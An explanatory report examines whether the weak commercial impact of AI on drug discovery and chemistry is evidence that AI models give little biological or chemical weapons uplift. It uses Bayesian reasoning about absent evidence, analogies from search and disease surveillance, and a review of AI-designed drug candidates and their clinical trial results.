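# Weak commercial impact as evidence about dangerous AI capability in biology and chemistry

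## The argument and the people who make it

AI models can answer detailed questions about biology and chemistry, help plan experiments and design new molecules. Governments and AI companies worry that these abilities could also help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives biology special attention because a virus can spread far beyond its initial target, so a successful attack could be unusually severe.

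People often answer this worry by pointing to industry. Drug companies and chemical manufacturers employ many trained scientists and pay well for tools that work. If a model could help an amateur make a weapon, they argue, it could surely help those professionals make medicines and materials, and new drugs would be arriving noticeably faster or costing less to develop. Since nobody has noticed much change, they conclude that the models cannot be as capable as the warnings suggest.

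The absence argument, as this report calls it, is the inference from "AI has not disrupted this industry" to "AI gives no hazardous uplift in the same field". Commercial disruption is a visible change that AI has caused in an industry's output, costs, success rates or structure. Hazardous uplift is the increase AI gives to a person's chance of causing serious biological or chemical harm, compared with the same person using other resources such as the internet. A model that recites a textbook therefore gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook. Novice uplift goes to people without laboratory training and expert uplift to people who already have it, and a model could give a good deal of one and hardly any of the other.

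### What the argument assumes

The underlying idea is that knowledge in these fields is dual use, meaning that it serves both peaceful and harmful purposes. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* recounts how researchers found that mustard gas had suppressed exposed soldiers' bone marrow and cut their white blood cell counts, which made the poison a candidate treatment for leukaemias and lymphomas. The same article describes scientists who feared that their study had turned an AI drug-discovery model into "a generator of likely dead molecules". But dual use is a matter of degree. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* treats a tool's value to engineering biology and its value to a would-be weapons developer as separate questions, and adds that the help AI can give depends on the stage of the work and on what the people involved can already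 do.

Written out in full, the absence argument has five premises:

1. The skills that would help an attacker are the skills that would help industry.
2. A model becomes useful to industry no later than it becomes useful to an attacker.
3. Industry would by now have adopted a useful model and got results from it.
4. The indicators people watch, such as drug approvals, development costs or productivity figures, would register those results.
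5. Those indicators show little.

If some model did give hazardous uplift, it would already be useful to industry, because its skills overlap with what industry needs and industry benefits at least as early as an attacker does. Industry would therefore have used it, and the indicators would have moved. They have hardly moved, so no model gives such uplift. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

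The argument depends on the overlap premise that whatever helps an attacker also helps industry. This is easy to confuse with the reverse claim, that whatever helps industry also helps an attacker, which does not support the argument. Even if every model able to cure a disease could also do harm, a model that cures nothing might still do harm. Several of the writers quoted below assert the reverse claim or something close to it.

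The conclusion also has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, the absence of commercial disruption rules out hazardous uplift. This requires the first four premises to hold without exception, so a single model that helped attackers first, or a single useful model that companies were slow to adopt, would be a counterexample. In the weak form, the absence of disruption only lowers the probability of hazardous uplift. This requires the absence of disruption to be more likely if the dangerous capability doesn't exist than if it does. How much more likely it is (the likelihood ratio) determines how far the probability of uplift should fall. The weak form is much easier to defend but much less reassuring, because a small reduction in the probability of a very large harm may not change what anyone should do.

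### Which models the argument is about

"AI" covers two different things in this debate. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text and can explain, plan and troubleshoot. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein structures or genomes, and predict or propose molecules. ZME Science's *Chatbots won't help anyone make weapons of mass destruction* argues that design tools are the more genuine concern, because chatbots rework existing material and AI that is really useful to science may also have the potential for misuse.

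The distinction between language models and design tools affects what a lack of commercial disruption could show. Worries about novices mostly concern language models, since a novice needs explanation and planning, while hopes for new drugs have rested heavily on design tools. Citing a shortage of AI-designed medicines as proof that a chatbot cannot help an amateur therefore applies evidence about one technology to another, which requires a much broader overlap premise.

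The gap between language models and biological design tools may be closing. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* includes a prediction that people will soon put their biological questions to AI agents, which will run a set of narrow biological tools and explain the results in ordinary language. The article notes that most of those tools are open-source and lack guardrails. If the prediction is right, a novice could use the design tools through a language model, and evidence about one would bear more directly on the other.

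### Versions in circulation

The most careful statement of the ordering premise, that industry benefits no later than attackers, comes from a 2025 comment thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. In it, tlevin, who works on AI policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and posts in a personal capacity, was discussing regulation. The proposal was to leave AI alone where its effects resemble those of the late-1990s internet, roughly 10% cumulative GDP growth, and to regulate it aggressively where it could kill billions of people. Evaluations before release would show which kind of system a developer had built.

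Matrice Jacobine, tlevin's opponent in the thread, doubted that the two sorts would separate so neatly. Jacobine pointed out that current language models already had some biological capability but had contributed almost nothing to economic growth, and asked why biology should be expected to lag behind every other skill. In reply, tlevin said the comparison was mismatched because it set scores on biology benchmarks against real economic effects. Comparing real effects in both areas, tlevin "would be pretty surprised" by a system that let laypeople dramatically surpass the state of the art in biological attack before earlier systems had helped professionals do their jobs somewhat better.

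A rough calculation supports the surprise. If labour accounts for about two-thirds of GDP, growth of 10% corresponds to automating about 15% of existing work by market value, and the easiest 15% would be automated first. On Jacobine's view, AI might be able to make a world-ending weapon, which nobody can make today, before it could automate that easiest 15%. This seemed unlikely to tlevin, especially because weapons work involves physical processes that AI would probably struggle with for a while, though tlevin conceded that it was not impossible.

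This is a good argument for a narrow claim. It concerns an extreme hazard, in which untrained people do something beyond the best current experts. It doesn't cover a novice who repeats a known harm, or an expert who works faster or fails less often. The early sign that tlevin would expect is also modest. Professionals can do their jobs "somewhat better" for years while drug approvals stay flat, so the comment gives much more reason to look for small gains among working scientists than to wait for an industry to change. The comment was also part of a case for testing models before release, so it isn't an argument for skipping the tests.

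To show that others in AI safety share the expectation, tlevin also pointed to the long-running debate over "takeoff speeds", meaning how abruptly AI will transform the world. Participants asked whether AI will double the economy over some four-year period before it doubles it within a single year. On this reading, many of them expect large economic effects well before AI threatens human survival. But a commenter on *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, an essay by the economist Eli Dourado, observed that weak economic impact is evidence against a gradual rise in AI that brings economic consequences, but leaves open a gradual rise in capability without them.

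Erik Hoel, an American neuroscientist, argued in July 2024 that AI could pose a serious risk while having little economic effect, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *All the existential risk, none of the economic impact*. He collected reports that AI could barely be found in macroeconomic data, including that output per hour in the United States was still below its pre-2020 trend. Hoel complained that humanity had taken on a lasting risk, perhaps one that would take a century to materialise, and had got almost nothing for it, whereas someone making the absence argument would conclude from the same data that AI was not dangerous. He also explained how a model could be very able and still earn hardly anything. AI learns best where data is plentiful, and things that people produce in enormous quantities, such as internet commentary, tend to be worth little.

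One of Hoel's readers drew the inference that the essay had left alone. If AI reached the stage of posing a real threat of doom, the reader commented, "it would also necessarily be able to do economically productive things", and the example given was coding: a high risk of doom was unimaginable without AI that was very good at it. With "necessarily" in it, this is close to the strong form. It also shows how such reassurance can expire. AI has become very good at coding since 2024, so anyone who relied on that particular sign has lost the comfort it gave. (Skill at coding does not, of course, establish that the danger has arrived. The reader made it a necessary condition, and nothing in the comment makes it a sufficient one.)

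A more recent version, and the closest to biology, is *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post that an anonymous biologist published in June 2026 after a US export-control directive had led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's model Fable 5. The biologist concedes that a model that was suddenly able to cure a disease might well be able to devise deadly toxins too. "But that is not the world we live in", the post continues, arguing that capabilities and science both advance gradually, if quickly, which leaves time for a measured response. The biologist also contrasts Anthropic's statement that its models are approaching thresholds of severe biological risk with the company's visible output in biology: a benchmark full of errors, a few slight blog posts and the purchase of a company with fewer than ten staff for $300 million.

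Neither strand fully supports the absence argument. The remark about cures is that an ability to cure implies an ability to harm, but the lack of cures would be reassuring only if harming were at least as hard as curing. Gradual progress is a better reason for calm, but only if somebody can see the early steps, and commercial results may be a poor place to look for them. Anthropic's thin record reflects on the company's competence as a biology laboratory and perhaps on the quality of its tests; what a stranger could do with its model is a separate question. The biologist does not think the models are useless, and calls their potential effect on biology "tremendous".

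Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, draws the closest link between usefulness and danger of anyone discussed here. He argues that people fear general-purpose digital agents because such agents would be the best at speeding up technological progress, and that nobody can remove the danger without removing some of the usefulness. This is very nearly the overlap premise, in the direction the absence argument needs. But Barnett does not draw that argument's conclusion, and could not easily do so, because he also expects that better medical AI would not be enough to cure cancer without a great deal of supporting industry. Since a capable model could therefore exist without producing cures, he rejects the premise that industry would have results to show by now.

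People who worry about AI and biology also appeal to the link between drug research and weapons research. They ask sceptics whether they would bet on language models having no effect on pharmaceutical research over the next several years and, if not, why weapons research would be different. Anyone who relies on the absence argument because they think the skills are the same, and is reassured by AI's weak impact on the drug industry, will have to be somewhat alarmed when that impact grows.

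*Omniscience is Not Omnipotence*, an essay on the physical limits of biological work, draws on a different kind of market evidence, prices. A common research antibody costs over a hundred dollars for around a tenth of a milligram, and the essay argues that the market would not settle at that price if such products were easy and cheap to make. It makes a similar point about cancer, arguing that scientists would not hide perfect cell therapies if they had them. The essay takes high prices and missing cures as evidence that biology is hard, even with written instructions. It grants that AI can explain protocols, help troubleshoot experiments and lower some informational barriers, but holds that thinking was never the main obstacle.

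The price of antibodies is reasonable evidence that biological production is difficult, but weaker evidence about AI. Uplift is a change in a person's chances of success, which a price at one moment cannot show. It would be more useful to know whether antibodies have become cheaper since capable models appeared. Even then, the price is what established suppliers charge professional customers, which may not reflect what an untrained person can newly do.

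### Two arguments that sound similar

The argument "There have been no AI-assisted attacks, so there is no capability" also reasons from something missing, but an attack requires somebody who wants to carry one out, and such people are few. Abi Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, drew on interviews with experienced laboratory practitioners to explain why biological attacks are so rare. They are hard to carry out, and biological weapons are also bad weapons, because the attacker cannot time or aim a spreading disease and cannot easily protect their own side without giving the plan away. By Olvera's count, only one bioterrorist attack since the 1980s has killed anyone, the anthrax letters of 2001. Attacks were this rare long before language models existed, so their continued rarity is very little evidence of what the models can do. The absence argument is stronger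 in this respect because there are always plenty of companies that want a cheaper drug, so lack of motive does not explain a failure to get one.

The argument that investors are not worried, so there is no danger, relies on other people's opinions. Hoel's essay cites the kind of evidence it uses, a Goldman Sachs index of firms with the most to gain from adopting AI, whose shares had failed to beat the wider market since the end of 2022. But a share price is a forecast of profits, and a useful tool that every competitor can buy may leave no extra profit for any of them. A supermarket's earnings also don't reflect the risk that a stranger misuses a model. On the broader question of whether to defer to markets when deciding which problems matter, Ben West wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that price signals are about as good as the judgment of a forum member who has thought about priorities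 more than 80% of the others have, and that about a week of thinking should be enough to do better.

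## When missing evidence counts as evidence

Failing to find something is evidence that it isn't there if a search would probably have found it. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives the example of a cabin in the snow. If there are no tracks outside, a bear probably hasn't come by, because it would have left some. But if a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, clean snow is equally likely whether or not a bear came by, so it isn't evidence either way. Not having seen tracks also isn't evidence if you haven't looked outside.

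In the absence argument, commercial disruption plays the part of the tracks. How much its absence is worth depends on two probabilities. Let H be the hypothesis that a model gives hazardous uplift. Let s be the probability that commercial disruption would be visible by now if H is true, which is the sensitivity of the indicator. Let f be the probability that disruption would be visible by now if H is false, since AI could transform an industry without helping anyone to do harm. The chance of seeing no disruption is then 1 − s if H is true and 1 − f if H is false, and the likelihood ratio of seeing nothing is

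(1 − s) / (1 − f)

By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, the new odds on H equal the old odds multiplied by this ratio. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the closer the ratio is to zero, the more reassuring the lack of disruption is.

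Suppose, for illustration, that someone is initially 30% confident that a model gives hazardous uplift. If s is 0.05 and f is 0.02, the ratio is 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, and the probability falls only to about 29%. If s is 0.8 and f is 0.1, the ratio is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and the probability falls to about 9%. The first result doesn't depend much on f. Since f cannot be less than zero, the ratio can never be lower than 1 − s, so the absence of an indicator with 5% sensitivity can lower the odds by at most 5%.

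Doctors use the same formula to decide how much a negative test should reassure a patient. *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) uses the example of smoking history as a sign of obstructive airway disease. About 28% of the patients with the disease had smoked at least 40 pack-years (a pack a day for 40 years, or the equivalent), against 1.4% of those without it. Smoking that much raises a patient's probability of disease from 10% to 69%. But most patients with the disease had smoked less, so lighter smoking has a likelihood ratio of 0.73 and lowers the probability only from 10% to about 7.5%. The absence of a sign can therefore be weak evidence against a disease even when its presence is strong evidence for it. Deeks and Altman add that a ratio below 0.1 usually counts as strong evidence for ruling out a disease. Even the more reassuring of the two examples above has a ratio of 0.22,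 which doesn't meet that standard.

### Two slogans

People often answer arguments of this kind with *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the title of a short article by the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995). The article criticizes calling a trial "negative" when it was too small to detect a difference. One trial compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. If the difference the researchers cared about was real, they had a 5% chance of getting a statistically significant result. By the usual convention, a trial also has about a 5% chance of a significant result when the treatments are equally good. So s and f were about the same, the likelihood ratio was about 1, and the negative result provided almost no evidence about whether the treatments differed by that much. The researchers concluded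 that the treatments were equally effective, even though their data allowed for cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, titled an essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, the opposite of the statisticians' slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The two conflict less than they seem to. If seeing a sign would raise the probability of a hypothesis, then looking for the sign and not seeing it must lower that probability at least a little. The size of the drop depends on how likely the sign was to appear. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2009), in *Absence of evidence and evidence of absence*, reads the statisticians' slogan as the claim that missing evidence is typically very weak evidence of absence.

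Quoting the slogan therefore doesn't refute the absence argument. As long as s is greater than f, a lack of disruption is some evidence against hazardous uplift. But s may not be greater. If governments and developers lock away the models they think are dangerous, like the friend who covers up the tracks, industry may never get to use those models. In an extreme case, s could drop below f, and a lack of disruption would then be slight evidence *for* danger.

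### One weak link

The sensitivity s combines the first four premises of the absence argument, and it helps to take them separately. Suppose that H is true. Illustrative values might be:

- 0.8 that the skills behind the uplift are ones that industry could also use;
- 0.7 that, if so, the model is already good enough to be useful to industry;
- 0.1 that, if it is useful, companies have adopted it and got results by now;
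- 0.9 that, if they have got results, the indicators people watch register them.

Multiplying the four gives 0.05, the value of s in the first example. Because adoption has been slow, the indicator is nearly worthless even to somebody who accepts the other three premises almost entirely. If those three were certain, s would rise only to 0.1.

Veterinary scientists routinely do this calculation to judge what they can infer about a disease from a lack of reported cases. Hadorn, Seric Haracic and Stärk (2008), in *Comparative assessment of passive surveillance in disease-free and endemic situation*, studied a livestock infection that authorities look for partly through farmers' reports. For Switzerland, they put the chance that a farmer calls a vet at about 0.2, the chance that the vet then takes samples at about 0.5, and the chance that the laboratory test detects the infection at 0.95. The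 chance that all three steps succeed is therefore less than 10%. A perfect test would raise it only to 10%, while farmers who called half the time would raise it to about 24%. Hadorn and colleagues estimated that a year of this surveillance nationwide had a 29% chance of detecting the infection if it was present at the level they were looking for, and that more alert farmers would raise this to 57%.

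Faster adoption would do the same for the absence argument. If the third factor rises from 0.1 to 0.8, s rises to about 0.40. The value of f should rise too, because companies that quickly adopt a dangerous model will also quickly adopt a harmless one. With f at 0.15, the likelihood ratio is about 0.70, and the probability of hazardous uplift falls from 30% to about 23%, a real reduction but not enough to remove the concern. Even instant and universal adoption would leave s at about 0.5, because the other three factors would still be uncertain.

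When Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, it was carrying two recorders, each with a beacon designed to send out an acoustic signal under water. Ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing, and this misleading silence helped to prolong the search by almost two years. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) explain how they later calculated how much the silence should count against the area the ships had covered. They allowed for the chance that the crash had destroyed the beacons, and they capped their estimate of sensor quality at 0.9 because such estimates tend to be optimistic. This gave a 77% chance that the ships would have heard a beacon if the wreck had been there, so they cut the probability assigned to that area to 23% of its earlier value before rescaling the probabilities across the whole map.

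The wreck was in the area already covered, and both beacons had apparently failed. The analysts had lowered the area's probability without ruling it out, and had also drawn a second map that assumed the beacons had failed. Their work therefore still guided the next search toward the wreck, which was found within a week. If the searchers had ruled out the area, they would have missed the wreck, as A. H. Welsh pointed out in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014).

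Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, said that it would have been better to estimate the wreck's location and whether the beacons had failed together. Hearing no signal would then have made it more likely that the beacons had failed, as well as less likely that the wreck was in the searched area. Similarly, a lack of disruption from AI is partly evidence that the models are weak and partly evidence that companies are slow to adopt them. Suppose someone considers adoption factors of 0.1 and 0.8 equally likely. If the model is dangerous, the lack of disruption should leave them about 61% confident in 0.1.

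The beacons also help show whether a lack of disruption in several industries is stronger evidence than a lack of disruption in one. Ten independent indicators, each as weak as the one in the first example, would together lower the 30% to about 24%. But the indicators for drugs, materials and chemicals are unlikely to be independent, since whatever slows adoption in one industry probably slows it in the others. Stone and colleagues calculated a 92% chance of detecting at least one beacon if the two survived or failed independently, but only 72%, the same as for a single beacon, if they survived or failed together.

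Multiplying probabilities can make the absence argument too easy to dismiss. Dividing adoption into ten steps and giving each a reasonable-looking 0.8 makes s about 0.1. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky criticises a similar forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which implies less than 2% overall. Once Trump had got through the first four, the same reasoning gave 25%, but prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky's main complaint is that each probability should assume that the earlier stages have succeeded. For instance, a company that has already found a model useful is much more likely to invest in using it widely than a company picked at random.

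Multiplying the probabilities in the chain also leaves out other routes to the same result. Even if H is true, AI tools unrelated to weapons might disrupt the drug industry. If their chance of doing so is independent of the chain and the same whether or not H is true, s in the slow-adoption example rises from 0.05 to about 0.07, and the answer stays at 29%. In the fast-adoption example, the answer falls from 23% to about 20%.

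### How long it has been, and which danger

However long the lags are, s is close to zero when a capability appears and grows from there, so early disappointment should change people's minds very little. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes*, a mathematical puzzle, illustrates the pattern with a document that has an 80% chance of being in one of a desk's eight drawers. After one empty drawer the chance is still 78%, and after four it is 67%, but after seven it is only 33%. Meanwhile, the chance that the next drawer contains the document rises from 10% to 33%. Falk and Lipson (1994) found in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* that people tend to get this combination wrong. Someone might likewise grow a little less worried with each year that passes without disruption, yet think disruption more likely next year than it was last year.

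Missing commercial impact counts as evidence only from the time the capability appears, which may be long after companies began using AI. A decade of modest results from machine learning in drug discovery provides hardly any evidence about a model released six months ago. Veterinary authorities have the same problem, because a country that was free of an infection last year may have imported it since. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes how analysts carry an estimate forward from one period to the next while allowing for the chance of a new introduction. Suppose a long and sensitive record had lowered the probability of hazardous uplift from existing models to 9%. If a new model then had a one-in-five chance of giving such uplift, assuming no existing model did, the probability that at least one model gives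 it would rise to about 27%.

The value of s also depends on what sort of uplift H refers to. Companies mostly employ trained people, so a model whose only dangerous effect is to bring a novice up to a basic level might do little for them. If this lowers the first factor from 0.8 to 0.2, the chain gives an s of about 0.01. Small flocks posed a similar problem for Hadorn and colleagues. They assumed that farmers would call a vet only after more than one animal showed the main sign of infection, which would not happen in a flock of fewer than 20, so the chance of detection there was zero. About 81% of Swiss flocks were that small, and no number of years without a detected case would have shown that they were healthy.

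Expert uplift overlaps more with what companies need, but it may take the form of fewer failed experiments or faster planning. A leading indicator such as time per design cycle might show these gains years before drug approvals do. Help in designing something new overlaps most with commercial research, so the first factor is high, but new designs also take a long time to become products. The absence argument is strongest against tlevin's extreme case, in which untrained people outperform the best current experts, because the second factor would then be close to 1.

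### Counting the same evidence both ways

Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* sets out a rule that gives the absence argument a simple test. Before anyone looks, the probability of a hypothesis must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(H) = P(H | disruption) × P(disruption) + P(H | no disruption) × P(no disruption)

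Anyone who counts a lack of disruption as evidence against danger, and so lowers the probability of H, must raise that probability if disruption arrives. The table applies this to the three illustrative cases, each starting from a probability of 30%.

| Case | s | f | Likelihood ratio of seeing nothing | Probability of H with no disruption | Probability of H once disruption arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
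| Slow adoption | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 29% | 52% |
| Fast adoption | 0.403 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 23% | 54% |
| Highly sensitive indicator | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 9% | 77% |

In the slow-adoption case, a roughly 97% chance of seeing no disruption and becoming very slightly less worried balances a roughly 3% chance of seeing disruption and becoming much more worried. Someone can therefore be barely reassured by the lack of AI-designed medicines and still be alarmed if many arrive. But treating their absence as no evidence at all and their arrival as proof would be inconsistent.

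Someone who finds the absence argument reassuring could ask themselves what they would conclude if AI halved the cost of developing a drug next year. If they would say that this was just better medicine and had nothing to do with weapons, then they think s and f are about equal, and the lack of such progress today shouldn't reassure them either. (They might also have good test results by then, which could outweigh the news from industry. The rule concerns what the disruption itself adds.)

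The people in Yudkowsky's historical examples failed this test in the other direction. In 1942, Earl Warren was campaigning for the internment of Japanese-Americans when a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage. Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". But sabotage would surely have alarmed him too, and sabotage and its absence cannot both raise the probability of the same threat. Anyone who treats a lack of disruption in the drug industry as a sign that dangerous capabilities must be hidden needs a specific reason, such as known restrictions on the dangerous models, and should then find disruption reassuring.

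### The objection that the numbers are invented

The numbers in these examples are invented, and Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a reply to Sober, makes a serious argument that this matters more when evidence is missing than when it is found. He considers an expedition looking for fossils of a form intermediate between two species, which would support the idea that the species share an ancestor. The expedition can find one only if the form existed, a specimen fossilised, and the expedition dug in the right place. Nobody knows the last two probabilities. They are the same whether or not the species share an ancestor, so they cancel out of the likelihood ratio if the expedition finds a fossil, but not if it finds nothing. Scientists can therefore agree that finding nothing counts against common ancestry without agreeing on how much, and Strevens argues that without some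 agreement on the degree, "agreement on the direction of confirmation is worthless".

His point applies quite closely to AI. Both s and f depend on the chance that companies adopt a useful model and that the indicators register the results. If disruption appears, that chance largely cancels out, which is why the last column of the table hardly differs between slow and fast adoption. If disruption doesn't appear, the strength of the absence argument depends almost entirely on that chance, which we have to guess.

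Strevens was interpreting the statisticians' slogan, not defending it, and he suspects that refusing to count missing evidence at all goes too far. People who have to act on such evidence use subjective numbers. Stone and colleagues point out that nobody can repeat a plane crash 1,000 times and record where the wreckage lands. The figure of 0.2 for Swiss farmers came from the lead author's personal experience. For a similar study, *Sensitivity of Bovine Tuberculosis Surveillance in Wildlife in France*, Rivière, Le Strat and colleagues (2015) sent a questionnaire to 16 experts, then let them revise their answers after seeing the results. The inputs are still subjective, but a critic can see which one to dispute.

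Anyone who thinks there is at most a 10% chance that industry would have adopted a useful model and got results by now can ignore the other three factors. If the chain is the only route to disruption, a lack of disruption cannot lower their prior from 30% to below about 28%. To treat the lack of disruption as strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.1 or less, someone has to defend a sensitivity of at least 90%. With four links in the chain, each would need to be about 97% reliable on average.

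Brewer argues in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that missing evidence can be worth citing even when its weight is uncertain. Researchers who study the distant past often cite missing evidence even when they didn't much expect to find any, and Brewer thinks they are right to, because doing so leads them to investigate the assumptions that connect the hypothesis to the evidence. In the argument from weak commercial impact, the assumption that most needs investigating is that industry would have had results by now if the capability existed.

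## What AI has changed so far in drugs, materials and chemistry

The fifth premise of the absence argument is that the indicators people watch show little change. This is true of drug approvals but much more doubtful for the early stages of drug discovery. In materials and chemistry, the answer depends largely on which claims survive checking.

### Drugs in human trials

Companies test a new drug on people in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a website that follows drugs made with AI, summarises these phases from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In Phase 1, 20 to 100 people take the drug so researchers can check its safety and find a dose. In Phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or another treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients and takes one to four years. About 70% of drugs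 pass Phase 1, 33% of those pass Phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those pass Phase 3, so only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 reach an application for approval.

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval when the tracker's editors last checked, on 18 November 2026. The table shows three leading candidates and one prominent failure.

| Candidate | Design began | What AI did | Stage in November 2026 | Result so far |
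|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine), for lung scarring | About 2019 | Chose the target and generated the molecule | Phase 3, main results expected October 2029 | Phase 2a: average change in lung capacity of +98.4 mL at the highest dose and −20.3 mL with placebo |
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus, now Takeda), for psoriasis | About 2016 | Machine learning alongside physics simulation, for a known target | FDA decision due mid-March 2027 | Phase 3: clear or almost clear skin in 69–71% of patients, against 11–13% on placebo |
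| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines), for severe asthma | 2018 or later | Optimised an antibody for a known target | Two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each | Main results expected late 2028 to early 2029 |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics), for the nerve disease ALS | 2022 or earlier | Identified the target | Stopped | Did not get beyond an early-stage trial |

Rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the clearest example of an AI drug. Insilico used one AI system to pick out a protein called TNIK, which nobody had tried to block in this disease, and another to generate molecules that would block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a candidate. Insilico announced its candidate in early 2021, so the work must have begun around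 2019, well before ChatGPT.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, gave 71 patients one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to check its safety. Across the groups, the share of patients who had an adverse event ranged from 71% on placebo to 83%, and liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL in the 17 on placebo.

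This is encouraging, but the groups were small. The 95% confidence interval is 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the top dose and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo, so the two overlap. Calculated roughly from those intervals, the difference between the groups is about 119 mL, with an interval of about −10 to 250 mL, which narrowly includes zero. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* wrongly gives 98.4 mL as the improvement over placebo, when it is the change from the patients' own starting point. Zuojun Xu, who led the trial, said in Insilico Medicine's announcement that larger studies would have to confirm the findings.

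Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced the larger study in July, and Insilico Medicine (2026) reported dosing the first patient in September. According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. If the results arrive on schedule in October 2029, it will have taken about ten years to get decisive results for a molecule that was found in 18 months.

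Zasocitinib is closer to the market. Takeda's *Zasocitinib* (2025) reports that about 30% of patients in the drug's two main Phase 3 trials had completely clear skin by week 16. In a separate trial against Sotyktu, an approved pill that works in the same way, zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in 35% of patients and Sotyktu in 14%, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Zasocitinib is clearly a good drug, but people dispute whether it is an AI drug.

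IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a consultancy's industry review, traces the work to around 2016, when Nimbus and the software company Schrödinger began using physics-based simulations to estimate how well different molecules would bind to a protein called TYK2. Bristol Myers Squibb was pursuing the same protein, and its drug, Sotyktu, won approval first. Nimbus used machine learning alongside the simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds. But it identified its drug compound in 2020, and its head of research, Peter Tummino, has declined to call it the first approved AI drug.

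If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, the approval would mainly show that simulation and machine learning from before 2020 helped chemists improve on a known idea. That is weak evidence about today's language models. Many headlines will probably call zasocitinib the first AI drug anyway, and some people will take the approval as the disruption that AI had not yet produced.

If zasocitinib counts as a success for AI, the failures of similar methods should count too. IntuitionLabs notes that Schrödinger halted its own cancer drug, SGR-2921, in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists VRG50635 among the field's high-profile setbacks. Like rentosertib, VRG50635 had an AI-identified target. A loose definition of "AI drug" adds both successes and failures, but people who argue about AI's record sometimes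 apply it to only one of the two.

### Success rates

The most widely quoted figures on how AI drugs perform come from Boston Consulting Group analysts. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), their paper in *Drug Discovery Today*, found that molecules from AI-focused biotech companies passed Phase 1 trials 80% to 90% of the time. ProMarket puts the number of molecules at about two dozen and the Phase 2 success rate at about 40%, a figure it describes as ordinary for the industry.

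How impressive these rates are depends on the comparison. ProMarket gives the usual Phase 1 rate as about half, whereas the FDA's figure is about 70%. For Phase 2, BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the investment-data company PitchBook compared the same 40% with an industry average of 29%. So people have used the same Phase 2 results to claim both that AI makes no difference and that it raises the success rate by more than a third.

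The samples are too small to settle whether AI has improved success rates in clinical trials. If 21 of 24 molecules passed Phase 1, the success rate would be 87.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 97%. That would exclude a true rate of 50% but not the FDA's figure of 70%. PitchBook noted that AI-focused companies had completed 10 trials. If the Phase 2 figure means four successes in ten, the interval runs from about 12% to 74%. Ten ordinary drugs, each with a 29% chance of success, would produce at least four successes about a third of the time. The Phase 2 result is therefore compatible with AI either doubling the success rate or lowering it.

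A Phase 1 advantage could have more than one explanation. Boston Consulting Group's analysts argued that AI is good at designing molecules with drug-like properties. PitchBook suggested that AI companies may be choosing better targets, but this is harder to reconcile with an ordinary Phase 2 success rate, because a badly chosen target usually shows up in Phase 2. A molecule can be safe, well absorbed and precise in binding its target protein, yet fail because that protein has little effect on the disease. The chemist Derek Lowe, whom IntuitionLabs cites as a sceptic, argues that AI has left the problems of choosing targets and predicting toxicity in humans largely unsolved.

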